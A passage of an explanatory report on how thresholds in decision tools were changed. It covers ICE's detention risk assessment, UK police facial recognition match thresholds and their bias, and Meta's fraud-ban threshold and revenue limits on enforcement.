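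Wu is charged with one count each of money laundering, securities fraud and wire fraud, and could receive up to 20 years in prison on each. In the civil case, the SEC wants him to give up the alleged gains with interest, pay a penalty and be barred from working with investment advisers. Prosecutors described him as a fugitive when they announced the charges, and West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025) reported that they were trying to seize his Manhattan apartment. Neither the SEC nor the prosecutors appear to have announced an arrest, plea or judgment since.

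## US immigration detention: successive edits to a risk tool

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests people whom the government wants to deport. Since 2012, its officers have used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) to help decide whom to hold while their cases proceed. ICE changed the RCA through its headquarters, with memos and version numbers, whereas the parameter changes at Two Sigma bypassed the firm's approval process. Even so, outsiders could not examine ICE's changes for years.

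### From arrest to recommendation

ICE piloted the RCA in Baltimore and Washington in July 2012 and was using it nationwide by the end of January 2013. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) reports that the tool then guided decisions on 350,000 to 450,000 people a year. The law requires ICE to detain some of these people, such as those with certain convictions, whatever their risk. ICE can choose whether to detain the rest, and regulations direct it to consider whether each person is dangerous or likely to abscond.

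An officer first checks for a "special vulnerability", such as pregnancy, serious illness or sole care of a child. The software then checks whether the law requires detention and calculates two scores. The public safety score comes mostly from criminal records. In the first version, a conviction from the past five years earned between 2 and 7 points depending on the offence. The flight risk score comes mostly from an interview. Having no stable address added 2 points, and having a US-citizen spouse or child subtracted 2. Thresholds on each score divide people into low, medium and high risk.

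A table of rules converts the two risk levels into one of four recommendations: release, detention without bond, detention with the option of bond, or "supervisor to determine", which leaves the decision to a supervisor without advice. Bond is a payment of at least $1,500 that lets a person leave detention while their case continues. The first version of the tool recommended release only for people at low risk on both scores.

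A supervisor makes the final decision in every case and can override the tool, but must write down a reason for doing so. When the tool returns "supervisor to determine", the supervisor does not have to give a reason because there is nothing to override. ICE does not disclose the risk levels to the detained person, their lawyer or the immigration judge who may later review the decision.

### Getting the rules out of ICE

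In 2014 Evans, Koulish and three colleagues requested the scoring rules under the Freedom of Information Act. ICE replied that it had no such records. The group sued, settled with the government in January 2017, and eventually received more than 1,700 pages of rules, memos and training material. They also received summary results for 1.4 million assessments and full details of 2,500.

ICE kept good technical records. It numbered each version of the tool and preserved the old scores alongside the new ones in a spreadsheet. Koulish and Evans (2020) point out in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* that the database also shows which version assessed each person. This let the two researchers work out years later why the tool had rated someone as medium risk. Many companies lack this link between a decision and the settings in force.

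Evans and Koulish asked for the data that justified each risk factor, its weight and any later change, but received none. Without knowing how often people with a given score fled or committed a crime, nobody can calculate how the RCA's thresholds trade off mistaken releases against needless detentions.

Secrecy also hid mistakes. The software treated a conviction for violating a protection order as grounds for mandatory detention, although Congress had not listed that offence as one that requires it. A lawyer who saw the rule could have spotted the error within hours. Evans and Koulish think it may have led ICE to deny bond to thousands of people.

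### The same facts under different rules

Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, counted 19 versions of the tool between 2012 and 2016. Many differed very little, but ICE made major revisions in January 2014 and February 2015. It changed the points for offences, the recommendations and the thresholds:

| Risk level | First version | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
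| Low public safety risk | 4 points or fewer | 3 or fewer | 3 or fewer |
| High public safety risk | 12 or more | 9 or more | 9 or more |
| Low flight risk | −5 or lower | −2 or lower | 1 or lower |
| High flight risk | 2 or more | 3 or more | 9 or more |

In January 2014 ICE raised the score from 2 points to 4 for a recent conviction for possessing a drug other than marijuana, and lowered the top of the low-risk band from 4 points to 3. For someone with no other offence, neither edit alone would have changed the risk level, because 4 points was low under the old threshold and 2 points is low under the new one. Together they raised the level from low to medium. If the person's flight risk was low, the recommendation changed from release to "supervisor to determine". An auditor who tested the edits separately would have missed this, which is a good reason for the FDA's advice that device makers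 assess planned changes in combination.

Two recent traffic offences scored 4 points under both of the first two sets of rules, but 4 points counted as low risk until January 2014 and medium risk afterwards. In February 2015 ICE cut the points for most traffic offences to zero, which made a driver with those offences low risk again. The change was sensible because some states refused licences to people without immigration papers, and driving without a licence is weak evidence that a person is dangerous.

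The February 2015 revision also changed what flight risk measured. The Obama administration had announced that it would give priority to deporting recent arrivals. ICE accordingly gave 14 points to anyone who had entered illegally after 1 January 2014, and stopped counting whether a person had previously absconded or broken the terms of a bond. Suppose somebody crossed the border in mid-2014, lives with close family and has a US-citizen spouse, with no other factors that count. Under the 2014 rules the flight score is

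−3 − 3 = −6, or low risk

and under the 2015 rules it is

14 − 1 − 1 = 12, or high risk.

The person is no more likely to flee than before. ICE had used a risk measure to carry out a policy about whom to deport. A supervisor who saw "high flight risk" on the screen could easily have mistaken it for a prediction.

In the same revision, ICE stopped the tool from recommending bond for anyone. This changed what a score could lead to and may have mattered more than any of the new thresholds.

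### Overrides as a pressure on thresholds

In February 2013, just after the national launch, supervisors were overriding the tool in 25% of cases. The most common reason was that it wrongly recommended bond for people in expedited removal, a fast-track deportation process. Supervisors changed those recommendations to detention without bond. The overrides drew attention to the design error, and ICE corrected the rule by August.

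The second most common reason was drunk driving. Supervisors were replacing bond with detention in roughly 30% of these cases. Some field offices had a policy of detaining every drunk driver, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. According to a presentation that Evans and Koulish obtained, ICE planned to check the scores against its current policy and change them if necessary. It could instead have asked the offices to justify their policies.

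An explicit aim of the January 2014 revision was to reduce overrides. In a memo to field offices, ICE headquarters said the new scoring would bring the tool closer to the decisions its users were already making, and that it expected "a decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override RCA recommendations". It also said the changes would put more weight on criminal records. Evans and Koulish found no sign that ICE had based the changes on crimes committed by people it had released as low risk.

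Some changes in that revision were more lenient. ICE reduced the points for petty theft and began recommending release for people with low public safety risk and medium flight risk. Among people in the New York area whom the law did not require ICE to detain, the tool's release recommendations rose from 61 in 2013 to 292 in 2014. An agency can bring a tool's recommendations closer to its staff's decisions by loosening some rules and tightening others.

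The override rate is still a poor target, because it measures agreement rather than accuracy. If supervisors detained everyone, a tool that always recommended detention would have an override rate of zero. ICE could also lower the rate by changing "release" to "supervisor to determine", even if supervisors made the same decisions as before. The drug-possession edits made this change for some people, so a supervisor who wanted to detain them no longer had to override the tool or explain why.

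Supervisors' disagreement with the tool also varied for reasons unrelated to its quality. Koulish and Calvo found that under one version, the rate fell from 30% to a little over 15% in the year after the 2012 election. Under another version, it rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached. The ICE officers' union endorsed Donald Trump on Monday 26 September 2016. Over the surrounding six weeks, officers disagreed with the tool in 26% of cases that it rated a low risk to public safety. The figure was 43.5% on the Tuesday and 53.1% on the Wednesday. Two days is a short period, but a sudden change in how dangerous the arrested people were is unlikely to explain the increase.

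Officers also disagreed more often with recommendations for people rated a low risk to public safety than for those rated a high risk. Under a version in use in 2012 and 2013, they disagreed with 33% of recommendations for the low-risk group and 18% for the high-risk group. By 2016 the figures were 20% and 2%. By then the tool recommended detention without bond for everyone in the high-risk group, so officers who favoured detention had almost no reason to disagree.

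Overrides can help an organisation set a threshold if it tracks what happens afterwards. The OCC advised banks to check whether applicants approved below the cutoff repaid their loans. ICE could similarly have tracked the people whom supervisors released against the tool's advice, and counted how many missed a hearing or committed a crime. People in detention can do neither, so ICE cannot tell from their records whether it needed to hold them.

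### The June 2017 update

President Trump signed two executive orders on immigration enforcement on 25 January 2017. The main record of how ICE then changed the RCA is 21 pages that ICE (2018) released to Jeremy Singer-Vine, a journalist at BuzzFeed News. Ten are slides dated 1 June 2017, one is an email, and the other ten reprint the orders.

One slide counts the tool's rules by the recommendation they lead to:

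| | Release | Supervisor to determine | Detain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6 | 31 | 35 |
| After | 0 | 31 | 41 |

Both rows add up to 72. The simplest explanation is that ICE changed six rules from "release" to "detain". But the totals would be the same if ICE had changed the six release rules to refer cases to a supervisor and changed six supervisor rules to "detain". Only comparing the individual rules can exclude that, and the agenda for the slides includes a complete list of them.

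ICE deployed the update on 5 June. The next morning, an email on behalf of Nathalie Asher, then acting assistant director for field operations, told field office directors that all the tool's recommendations would now comply with the two orders. She encouraged them to forward the message and to have staff look at the training materials. The email did not mention that the tool would no longer recommend release.

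These pages contain much of what a change record needs: the date, the number of rules before and after, the office that analysed the change and the policy behind it. But the agenda has no item for approval or for the number of people affected, and the overview of changes and the email don't cover them either. The slide labels the new rules the "recommended state", so presumably somebody had to accept the recommendation, but it does not name them.

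The executive orders do not fully explain the change. One directs the government to ensure the detention of people arrested for immigration violations "to the extent permitted by law", which supports a stricter tool, but neither mentions the RCA or directs ICE to remove a recommendation. Someone at ICE still had to decide that detention was the right default for a person with low scores on both measures, and that this default was lawful when regulations required a case-by-case decision.

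Singer-Vine had requested all documents produced during the modification that mentioned the RCA by name or used the word "algorithm". ICE's search found only these 21 pages. ICE may never have estimated the effect of the change, or its search may have missed the estimate. ICE had told Evans and Koulish that it had no scoring rules, so its failure to find a document is weak evidence that none exists.

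### What happened in New York

The best evidence of the changes' effects comes from ICE's New York field office, which covers the city and nearby counties. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) requested the office's data in July 2018 and sued for it that December. Koulish and Evans analysed the data. The table covers people whom the law did not require ICE to detain, and its 2019 figures cover only part of the year.

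| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release | 7.4% | 4.2% | 5.4% | 5.0% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Tool referred to supervisor | 24.6% | 19.8% | 22.4% | 15.4% | 13.4% | 10.7% |
| ICE released the person | 26.1% | 6.0% | 5.5% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| ICE set a bond | 14.3% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Detained without bond, among those at low risk on both scores | 35% | 76% | 61% | 86% | 96% | 96% |

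The largest fall came two years before the update that drew public attention. ICE released or set a bond for 40% of these people in 2014, but only 8% in 2015, after the tool stopped recommending bond. ICE changed its priorities at the same time, so part of the fall may reflect a change in whom it was arresting. By 2016 the rate was already low, except among people with low scores on both measures. ICE released or set a bond for 39% of that group in 2016, but only 4% in 2018.

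The June 2017 update does not explain all of that later fall either. Supervisors in New York were already rejecting the tool's advice more often. For people rated a low risk to public safety, the override rate rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May, then dropped quickly after the update. As in 2014, ICE had changed the tool to match what its staff were doing.

The update also changed which decisions supervisors had to explain. Before 5 June, a supervisor who detained someone against a release recommendation had to write down why. Afterwards, if the six rules did become "detain" rules, a supervisor had to write down a reason for releasing the same person but not for detaining them. ICE would therefore have stopped collecting reasons for the decisions that its critics later challenged in court.

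A 2018 Reuters investigation, which Evans and Koulish cite, found that detention of people with no criminal history had tripled nationally. It is unclear from that figure how much of the increase the tool caused, because ICE was also arresting many more people without criminal records.

### Fewer referrals under 31 rules

The number of rules that referred people to a supervisor did not change in 2017, but the share of people referred fell from 22% in 2016 to 11% in 2019. This is possible because a rule can apply to many people or to hardly any, and ICE can move people from one rule to another by changing how it scores them, without editing the rule they used to meet.

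ICE did change the scoring in the same update. The tool had offered separate answers for illegal entry before and after 1 January 2014. The slides recommend replacing these with a single answer, "Illegal/Unknown entry". According to the American Civil Liberties Union statement *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, the 2017 changes put longstanding residents in the high-risk category.

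Under the 2015 rules, if someone posed a medium risk to public safety, the tool referred their case to a supervisor when their flight risk was low and recommended detention when it was high. Among people detained in New York with medium public safety risk, the number with low flight risk fell from 383 in 2016 to 221 in 2018, while the number with high flight risk rose from 17 to 764. The tool probably recommended detention for many people whose cases it would previously have referred to a supervisor.

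This does not fully explain the fall in referrals. The 2015 rules also sent people with low public safety risk and high flight risk to a supervisor, and about 740 people in New York had that combination in 2018. But the tool referred only 440 people in total that year, so at least 300 of the 740 must have received a different recommendation. Other rules may have taken precedence, as some apparently did in 2016, when referrals were also lower than the 2015 table would predict. Or ICE may have changed which combinations went to a supervisor while keeping the total at 31. To find out, an auditor would need the wording of each rule and the number of people it applied to, both before and after the update.

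Koulish and Evans suspected that ICE had replaced "release" with either a referral to a supervisor or detention with bond, but neither explanation fits well. Changing all six rules to refer cases to a supervisor would by itself have raised the total to 37, and the tool did not recommend bond for anyone in the New York data from 2016 onwards.

### ICE's defence and the court case

The slides describe the RCA as "simply a recommendation" that a supervisor can accept or override, and Matthew Bourke, an ICE spokesman, made the same point after the change became public. But The Intercept, reporting on a lawsuit against the New York office, said that the office had departed from the tool's recommendations less than 1% of the time since 2017. Supervisors overrode the tool too often from February to May of that year for the figure to include those months, so it can apply only to the period after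 the update. The lawsuit also said that immigration judges granted bond to about 40% of the people ICE had detained, which suggests that case-by-case review would have freed many of them sooner.

The NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders, a public defender organisation, brought that lawsuit in 2020 on behalf of people detained by the New York office. They argued that the office had an unannounced policy of releasing almost nobody. According to an expert's analysis described in Midpage's summary of the case, the share of people released, with or without bond, fell from about 30–40% in 2013 and 2014 to 1–2% in 2018 and 2019.

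*Velesaca v. Decker* (2020), signed on 4 May, explains why the federal district court in Manhattan granted a preliminary injunction. The plaintiffs said in ACLU's *NYCLU and Bronx Defenders Statement on Preliminary Injunction in No-Release Lawsuit* that the order required the office to end its no-release policy and assess people individually. They later went back to court, saying an ICE official had revealed that the agency was refusing to obey the order to stop using the tool.

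The two sides settled in March 2022. According to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022), the New York office agreed not to adopt a blanket policy against release, but the settlement did not require a particular outcome in any individual case. That limit is reasonable, since a court can't decide in advance who should go free, but it meant the office could detain nearly everyone and still say it had considered each person separately.

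In March 2025 the plaintiffs asked the court to enforce the settlement. They said that the office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2025). The judge found the office in noncompliance. Newsday reported that this finding was based on figures showing that ICE had released 0.8% of people and set a bond for another 0.4% between the settlement and February 2025. The release rate was lower and the detention rate higher than in 2018, a year the plaintiffs' complaint already covered. The judge ordered ICE to comply and kept it under monitoring until it does, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

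It is unclear whether ICE was still using the RCA in 2025 and 2026 and, if so, with which rules. The judge could find a breach from the release figures alone. But a detainee challenging the reason for their detention would need to know whether the tool recommended it or a supervisor chose it, and the figures don't show that.

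## UK police facial recognition: a match threshold raised and then reversed

In autumn 2024 British police raised the threshold on their national facial recognition search because tests had shown that the search wrongly matched some groups far more often than others. They reversed the change a month later, after forces complained of losing leads. As at ICE, staff who disliked a tool's output got the tool changed, but the police also recorded both the benefits and the drawbacks of the stricter setting, which ICE did not.

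### From a suspect's image to a list of candidates

The Police National Database (PND) holds more than 19 million custody photographs. Forces run about 25,000 facial searches of it a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, called the probe, which may come from CCTV, a doorbell camera or social media. Cognitec software then scores how closely the probe resembles the stored photographs.

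The match threshold is the score a photograph must reach to appear in the officer's search results, and a second setting caps the number of results. A trained operator compares the faces by eye and passes any likely match to an investigator, who is supposed to find other evidence before acting on it.

A false positive is a search that returns someone even though the suspect isn't in the database. This puts a person at risk because the police hold their photograph, though they may never have been convicted of anything. A miss may leave a victim's case unsolved.

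### The laboratory's test

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to test the software. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes searches for 401 volunteers recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets. The gallery held about 180,000 custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, divided equally among Asian, Black and white men and women. The testers ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's photograph added to the gallery and 3,914 without it.

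With no threshold, the software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But every search then returns someone, so an officer looking for a suspect who isn't in the database would get a list of other people. The table gives the results at five thresholds.

| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Suspect found when present** | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |
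| **False positives, everyone** | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Women | 41.7% | 18.7% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Men | 23.2% | 7.3% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Asian | 43.7% | 18.6% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Black | 51.0% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| White | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.04% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
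| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Aged 12–20 | 33.8% | 13.5% | 3.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Aged 21–29 | 44.5% | 20.0% | 5.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Aged 30–41 | 36.9% | 15.2% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Aged 42–76 | 15.7% | 3.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Each reduction in the threshold produces more false positives per extra suspect found than the last. If police ran 1,000 searches for people in the gallery and 1,000 for people not in it, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 would find 71 more suspects and produce 27 more false positives. Lowering it again to 0.70 would find only 8 more suspects and produce 299 more false positives, or about 37 for each extra suspect.

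Real searches won't produce exactly these rates. The volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp and well framed, whereas CCTV images often aren't, and a blurred probe can lower the score of a true match. The PND also has about a hundred times as many photographs, which gives strangers more chances to score above the threshold.

### Why one threshold treats groups differently

The software applies the same threshold to everyone, but strangers' scores are higher in some groups than in others. At 0.80, a search for a Black woman who was not in the database returned a stranger 9.9% of the time. For white women, the threshold would have to fall to about 0.71 to produce false positives as often. Few strangers score near 0.80, so a modest upward shift in a group's scores can multiply the number who cross it.

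At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black women was about 100 times the rate for white women. That ratio is imprecise because the white women's rate of 0.1% represents roughly one false positive. Still, the difference between white volunteers and the other two ethnic groups was far too large to be due to chance.

At a threshold of 0.70, the ratio between the rates for Black and white women drops to about 5, but the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 57. The lower threshold therefore looks less biased if judged by the ratio and much more biased if judged by the gap, so a change record that mentions bias needs to give the rates themselves.

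At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives for any group, but it missed 13.1% of Black volunteers, 8.7% of white volunteers and 2.1% of Asian volunteers. At 0.85 it found 97.4% of people overall, and the laboratory found no statistically significant differences in false positives between groups. On these images, moving from 0.80 to 0.85 would have removed more than 90% of false positives and missed another 1.6% of the suspects.

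Who police search for also affects who is wrongly matched, because most false matches belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe photograph. The laboratory recalculated its results as if the probes had followed national arrest figures, in which Black women account for 1% of arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women still made up 9% of the people wrongly matched at the top of the list. Part of the excess arose because one in six photographs in the test gallery showed a Black woman.

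### The reversal

According to *Police*, a 2026 written answer to Parliament by the policing minister, Sarah Jones, the Home Office had draft findings of a potential bias in March 2024, and police chiefs learned of it that September. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, December 2025) that the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates forces across the country, ordered the match threshold raised to a level that greatly reduced the bias. The NPCC reversed the decision the following month.

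The NPCC's documents give a reason for each setting. The higher threshold "significantly reduces the impact of bias" by race, age and gender, but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". The share of searches returning a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

Wilding and Boffey write that their outlets had seen the documents but don't explain how they got them. Liberty Investigates belongs to Liberty, a civil liberties group that has supported a legal challenge to police facial recognition, but the article quotes the police's reasons directly.

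### How many true matches did the police lose?

A fall from 56% to 14% sounds like the loss of three-quarters of the system's value. But a "possible match" is any search that returns a candidate, including one that returns only strangers. Let p be the share of searches in which the suspect is in the database, h the share of those suspects the software finds, and f the false-positive rate. Then, roughly,

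share of searches returning a candidate = p × h + (1 − p) × f

The NPCC's percentages give the left-hand side at two thresholds. They don't reveal p, h or f, and very different values fit. Here are two invented cases, each for 10,000 searches:

| | Mostly strangers | All true matches |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects in the database | 1,450 | 5,650 |
| True matches, before and after | 1,440 → 1,400 | 5,600 → 1,400 |
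| False positives, before and after | 4,160 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| True matches lost | 40 | 4,200 |

Both cases produce a fall from 56% to 14%. In the first, the higher threshold spared thousands of strangers and the police lost almost nothing, while in the second it made the system ineffective.

The laboratory's figures point towards the first case. At a threshold of 0.90, the software still found 92% of the volunteers. If it did as well on real probe images, and the NPCC's higher threshold was no stricter than 0.90, then at most 15% of the suspects could have been in the database. At least 41 of the original 56 percentage points would then have come from searches that returned only images of other people.

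However, poor images could have lowered the scores of true matches so much that the new threshold excluded many of them. The laboratory warns that the threshold may need tuning to image quality. Image quality is a known problem in Scotland, where police ran 3,813 facial searches of the PND in 2023–24, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* puts the Scottish match rate at 2%. If most forces confirm matches at a similar rate, the great majority of the 56% were false leads.

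The police could have settled the question by following up the searches that returned a candidate at the old threshold and nothing at the new one. At 25,000 searches a month, there would be about 10,500 of these, and a sample of a few hundred would have been enough to show how often the candidate was the suspect. U.S. Bank ran the same kind of test on alerts just below its thresholds. Wilding and Boffey report no such count by the police.

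Even an accurate count of correct and false matches would not settle where to set the threshold. Police might reasonably look through 40 strangers to find one murderer, but not one shoplifter. A single national threshold applies the same trade-off to both crimes.

### What the human check catches

The forces argued that the bias posed little risk because people, not software, decide whom to arrest. This argument has merit, since an operator who quickly rejects a wrong match does the stranger no harm. But the software selects strangers who resemble the suspect, so the operator has to judge the faces that are hardest to tell apart.

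*The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) describes a case in which the check failed. In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer of South Asian background, for a burglary in a town he had never visited. They held him for 10 hours before questioning him. The police had kept his photograph since 2021, when they had arrested him by mistake and released him without charge. Thames Valley Police later acknowledged that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology".

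The reversal could have led to Choudhury's arrest only if his match score fell between the two thresholds. In that case, the police would not have seen his photograph had the NPCC kept the higher threshold. With a score above both, he would have appeared in the results anyway. Checking this requires his score, the threshold in force that day and the threshold the NPCC had abandoned.

In November 2025, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom officers had wrongly arrested after he appeared 32nd in a list of matches. A cap of 20 candidates would have kept him off the list whatever the threshold, so the change record should also include list length. According to NPCC documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from PND searches as of that month. Both statements could be true if South Wales had searched a different database, but the NPCC's count also depends on forces recognising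 and reporting their mistakes.

### Who decided, and who knew

One chief constable sets the threshold for every force on the NPCC's behalf, according to a later answer by Jones (2026), in *Police*. The Home Office issues no guidance on what the threshold should be. In December 2025, Jones had described the Home Office as the system's provider and the forces as its users. As users, the forces must meet the Public Sector Equality Duty, a legal duty to consider how their decisions affect people of different races, ages and sexes.

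The chief constable therefore had the authority to raise the threshold and to lower it again. No one independent of the forces could refuse a change. The forces wanted more leads, and a senior officer acting for their own national body decided whether they should have them. The officer's name does not appear in Jones's answer or in the newspaper account.

In another written answer, *Biometrics*, Lord Hanson (2025) says ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024. The NPCC reversed its decision at about that time, but he doesn't mention the reversal. He says testing helps to ensure that police use algorithms at settings where significant bias is "reduced to negligible levels", although the police had tried such a setting and abandoned it.

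The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias in late November 2025, about 20 months after the Home Office saw the draft findings. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Hanson's answer correctly states that the Home Office briefed the ICO before publishing the laboratory's report, but it did so only days before. Nobody has a duty to report threshold changes to the ICO, and it can't question changes it doesn't know about.

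Another possible check, the biometrics commissioner who oversees police use of the technology, was missing for much of this period. The post was vacant for almost a year until November 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

### The replacement algorithm and the undisclosed setting

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the company Idemia, and its test results are much better. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers. No stranger scored above 3,051 and no true match scored below 3,981, so any threshold between those scores gave no errors for any group. (Idemia's scale has nothing to do with Cognitec's.)

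The group differences return outside that range. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, although with so few volunteers the difference between ethnic groups was not statistically significant. The safe range may also narrow in use, because a larger database will contain closer lookalikes and CCTV images will lower the scores of true matches. If forces then ask for more leads, the chief constable will face the same choice as in 2024.

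Newer software from the existing supplier might also have helped. The PND uses version 5.5 of Cognitec's program. The company says it has greatly reduced bias in later versions, up to the current 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

In late March 2026 the new system had not yet been trialled with police, and Jones told Parliament that trials would take place in the following months. The police inspectorate was due to start examining whether the old algorithm's bias had affected anyone. When an MP asked in January for an estimate of misidentifications, Jones gave none and pointed to the inspection. The ICO has audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The audits covered retrospective searches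 at Leicestershire Police. The forces accepted all the recommendations at least in part.

The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. In an answer on 25 March 2026, Jones explained who sets the threshold but did not give the number. The Home Office has disclosed only that, at the operational setting, the software finds a suspect who is in the gallery in over 99% of searches. According to the laboratory's table, that figure rules out thresholds of 0.85 and 0.90 but is equally consistent with about 0.80 and 0.70. In searches for Black women who were not in the gallery, the software returned a stranger one time in ten at 0.80 and seven times in ten at 0.70.

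## Meta and EviCore: thresholds weighed against revenue

The public knows how sure Meta must be before it bans an advertiser for fraud only because of leaked internal documents, which Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on in November 2025. Before Meta's automatic auctions for advertising space, its software estimates the chance that each advertiser is committing fraud. Meta bans the advertiser if the estimate is at least 95%. Advertisers who fall below 95% but still look like probable scammers must pay more to win an auction, a surcharge that Meta introduced in 2024 and calls a penalty bid.

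Meta earns money from the fraudsters it fails to ban. EviCore reviews treatment requests for US health insurers and can earn more when it approves fewer requests. Both companies therefore have a financial interest in where they set their thresholds.

### A wrongful ban against a missed fraudster

For Meta, a false positive is a ban on an honest advertiser, and a false negative is a fraudster who keeps advertising. The formula for the weight implied by a threshold gives

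C_FN / C_FP = (1 − 0.95) / 0.95 = 1/19

With a 95% threshold for banning advertisers, Meta in effect treats a wrongful ban as 19 times worse than a missed fraudster. If Meta's estimates are calibrated, 94 of every 100 advertisers who score 94% are fraudsters, and Meta keeps all 100 to avoid banning the six honest ones.

The penalty bid makes this less extreme, because a fraudster who pays more wins fewer auctions and reaches fewer people. Suppose the surcharge prevents half the harm and costs an honest advertiser a tenth as much as a ban would. Meta is then choosing between a ban and a surcharge, and the two are equally good at 95% when

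0.05 × 0.9 × C_FP = 0.95 × 0.5 × C_FN

On those invented figures, a wrongful ban counts as about 10.6 times as bad as a missed fraudster.

One argument for a high threshold is that a small business that finds its customers on Facebook could lose most of its sales to a mistaken ban. Another is that a banned fraudster can often sign up again under a new name, so a ban prevents less harm than it seems to. But missed fraudsters mostly harm Meta's users. According to a document from November 2024, Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk. According to another document, the anticipated penalties were up to $1 billion. If Meta had considered only its own money, it would have had little reason to ban anyone. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that Meta fights scams because neither its users nor legitimate advertisers want them.

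Meta also treated some advertisers more leniently than others. It would block a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, and some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being shut down. It is unclear how these limits worked alongside the 95% threshold, but a change record that covered only the threshold would omit them.

### A cap on what enforcement could cost

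In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspect advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, according to a February 2025 document. Reuters calculated this as about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge told colleagues, "we have specific revenue guardrails", and said the limit covered both scam ads and "benign" ones blocked by mistake.

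The cap is a second tolerance parameter because it limits how much fraud the team can remove, however high the software scores an advertiser. Suppose the advertisers who score 95% or more would have spent $200 million in those six months. The team would reach the cap after banning advertisers who account for about two-thirds of that spending, and the rest would keep advertising. The effective threshold would have risen, as it did when U.S. Bank limited its alerts to what its staff could handle, but the setting would still be 95%. Honest advertising that the team blocks by mistake also counts toward the cap, so each dollar of it reduces the amount of scam advertising the team can block by a dollar.

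The cap was only about 4% of the $3.5 billion that Meta earned from its riskiest scam ads in half a year. Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser's identity could eventually cost it up to 4.8% of its revenue, or 32 times the cap, on top of about $2 billion to set up the checks.

Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Some of the other figures support this. Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue that came from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a much larger reduction than 0.15%. In 2025 it also removed four fraudulent campaigns that brought in $67 million a month, or about $400 million over six months. Both actions could still fit under a hard limit if other advertisers bought most of the ad space, because Meta's net loss would then be much smaller.

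Revenue restrained enforcement in at least one case. In May 2025 Meta's staff found that 800 Chinese advertising accounts had produced $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies that controlled the accounts, another said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8 million of the ads, and wanted to check first that the advertising growth staff didn't object. Stone said these numbers weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

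### Meta's reply and the actions of 2026

Stone said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

The leaked documents may well be selective, and there could be a later memo lowering the threshold that Reuters has not seen. But Stone's objection to the revenue estimate has no bearing on the 95% threshold, which he did not dispute in the replies that Reuters published.

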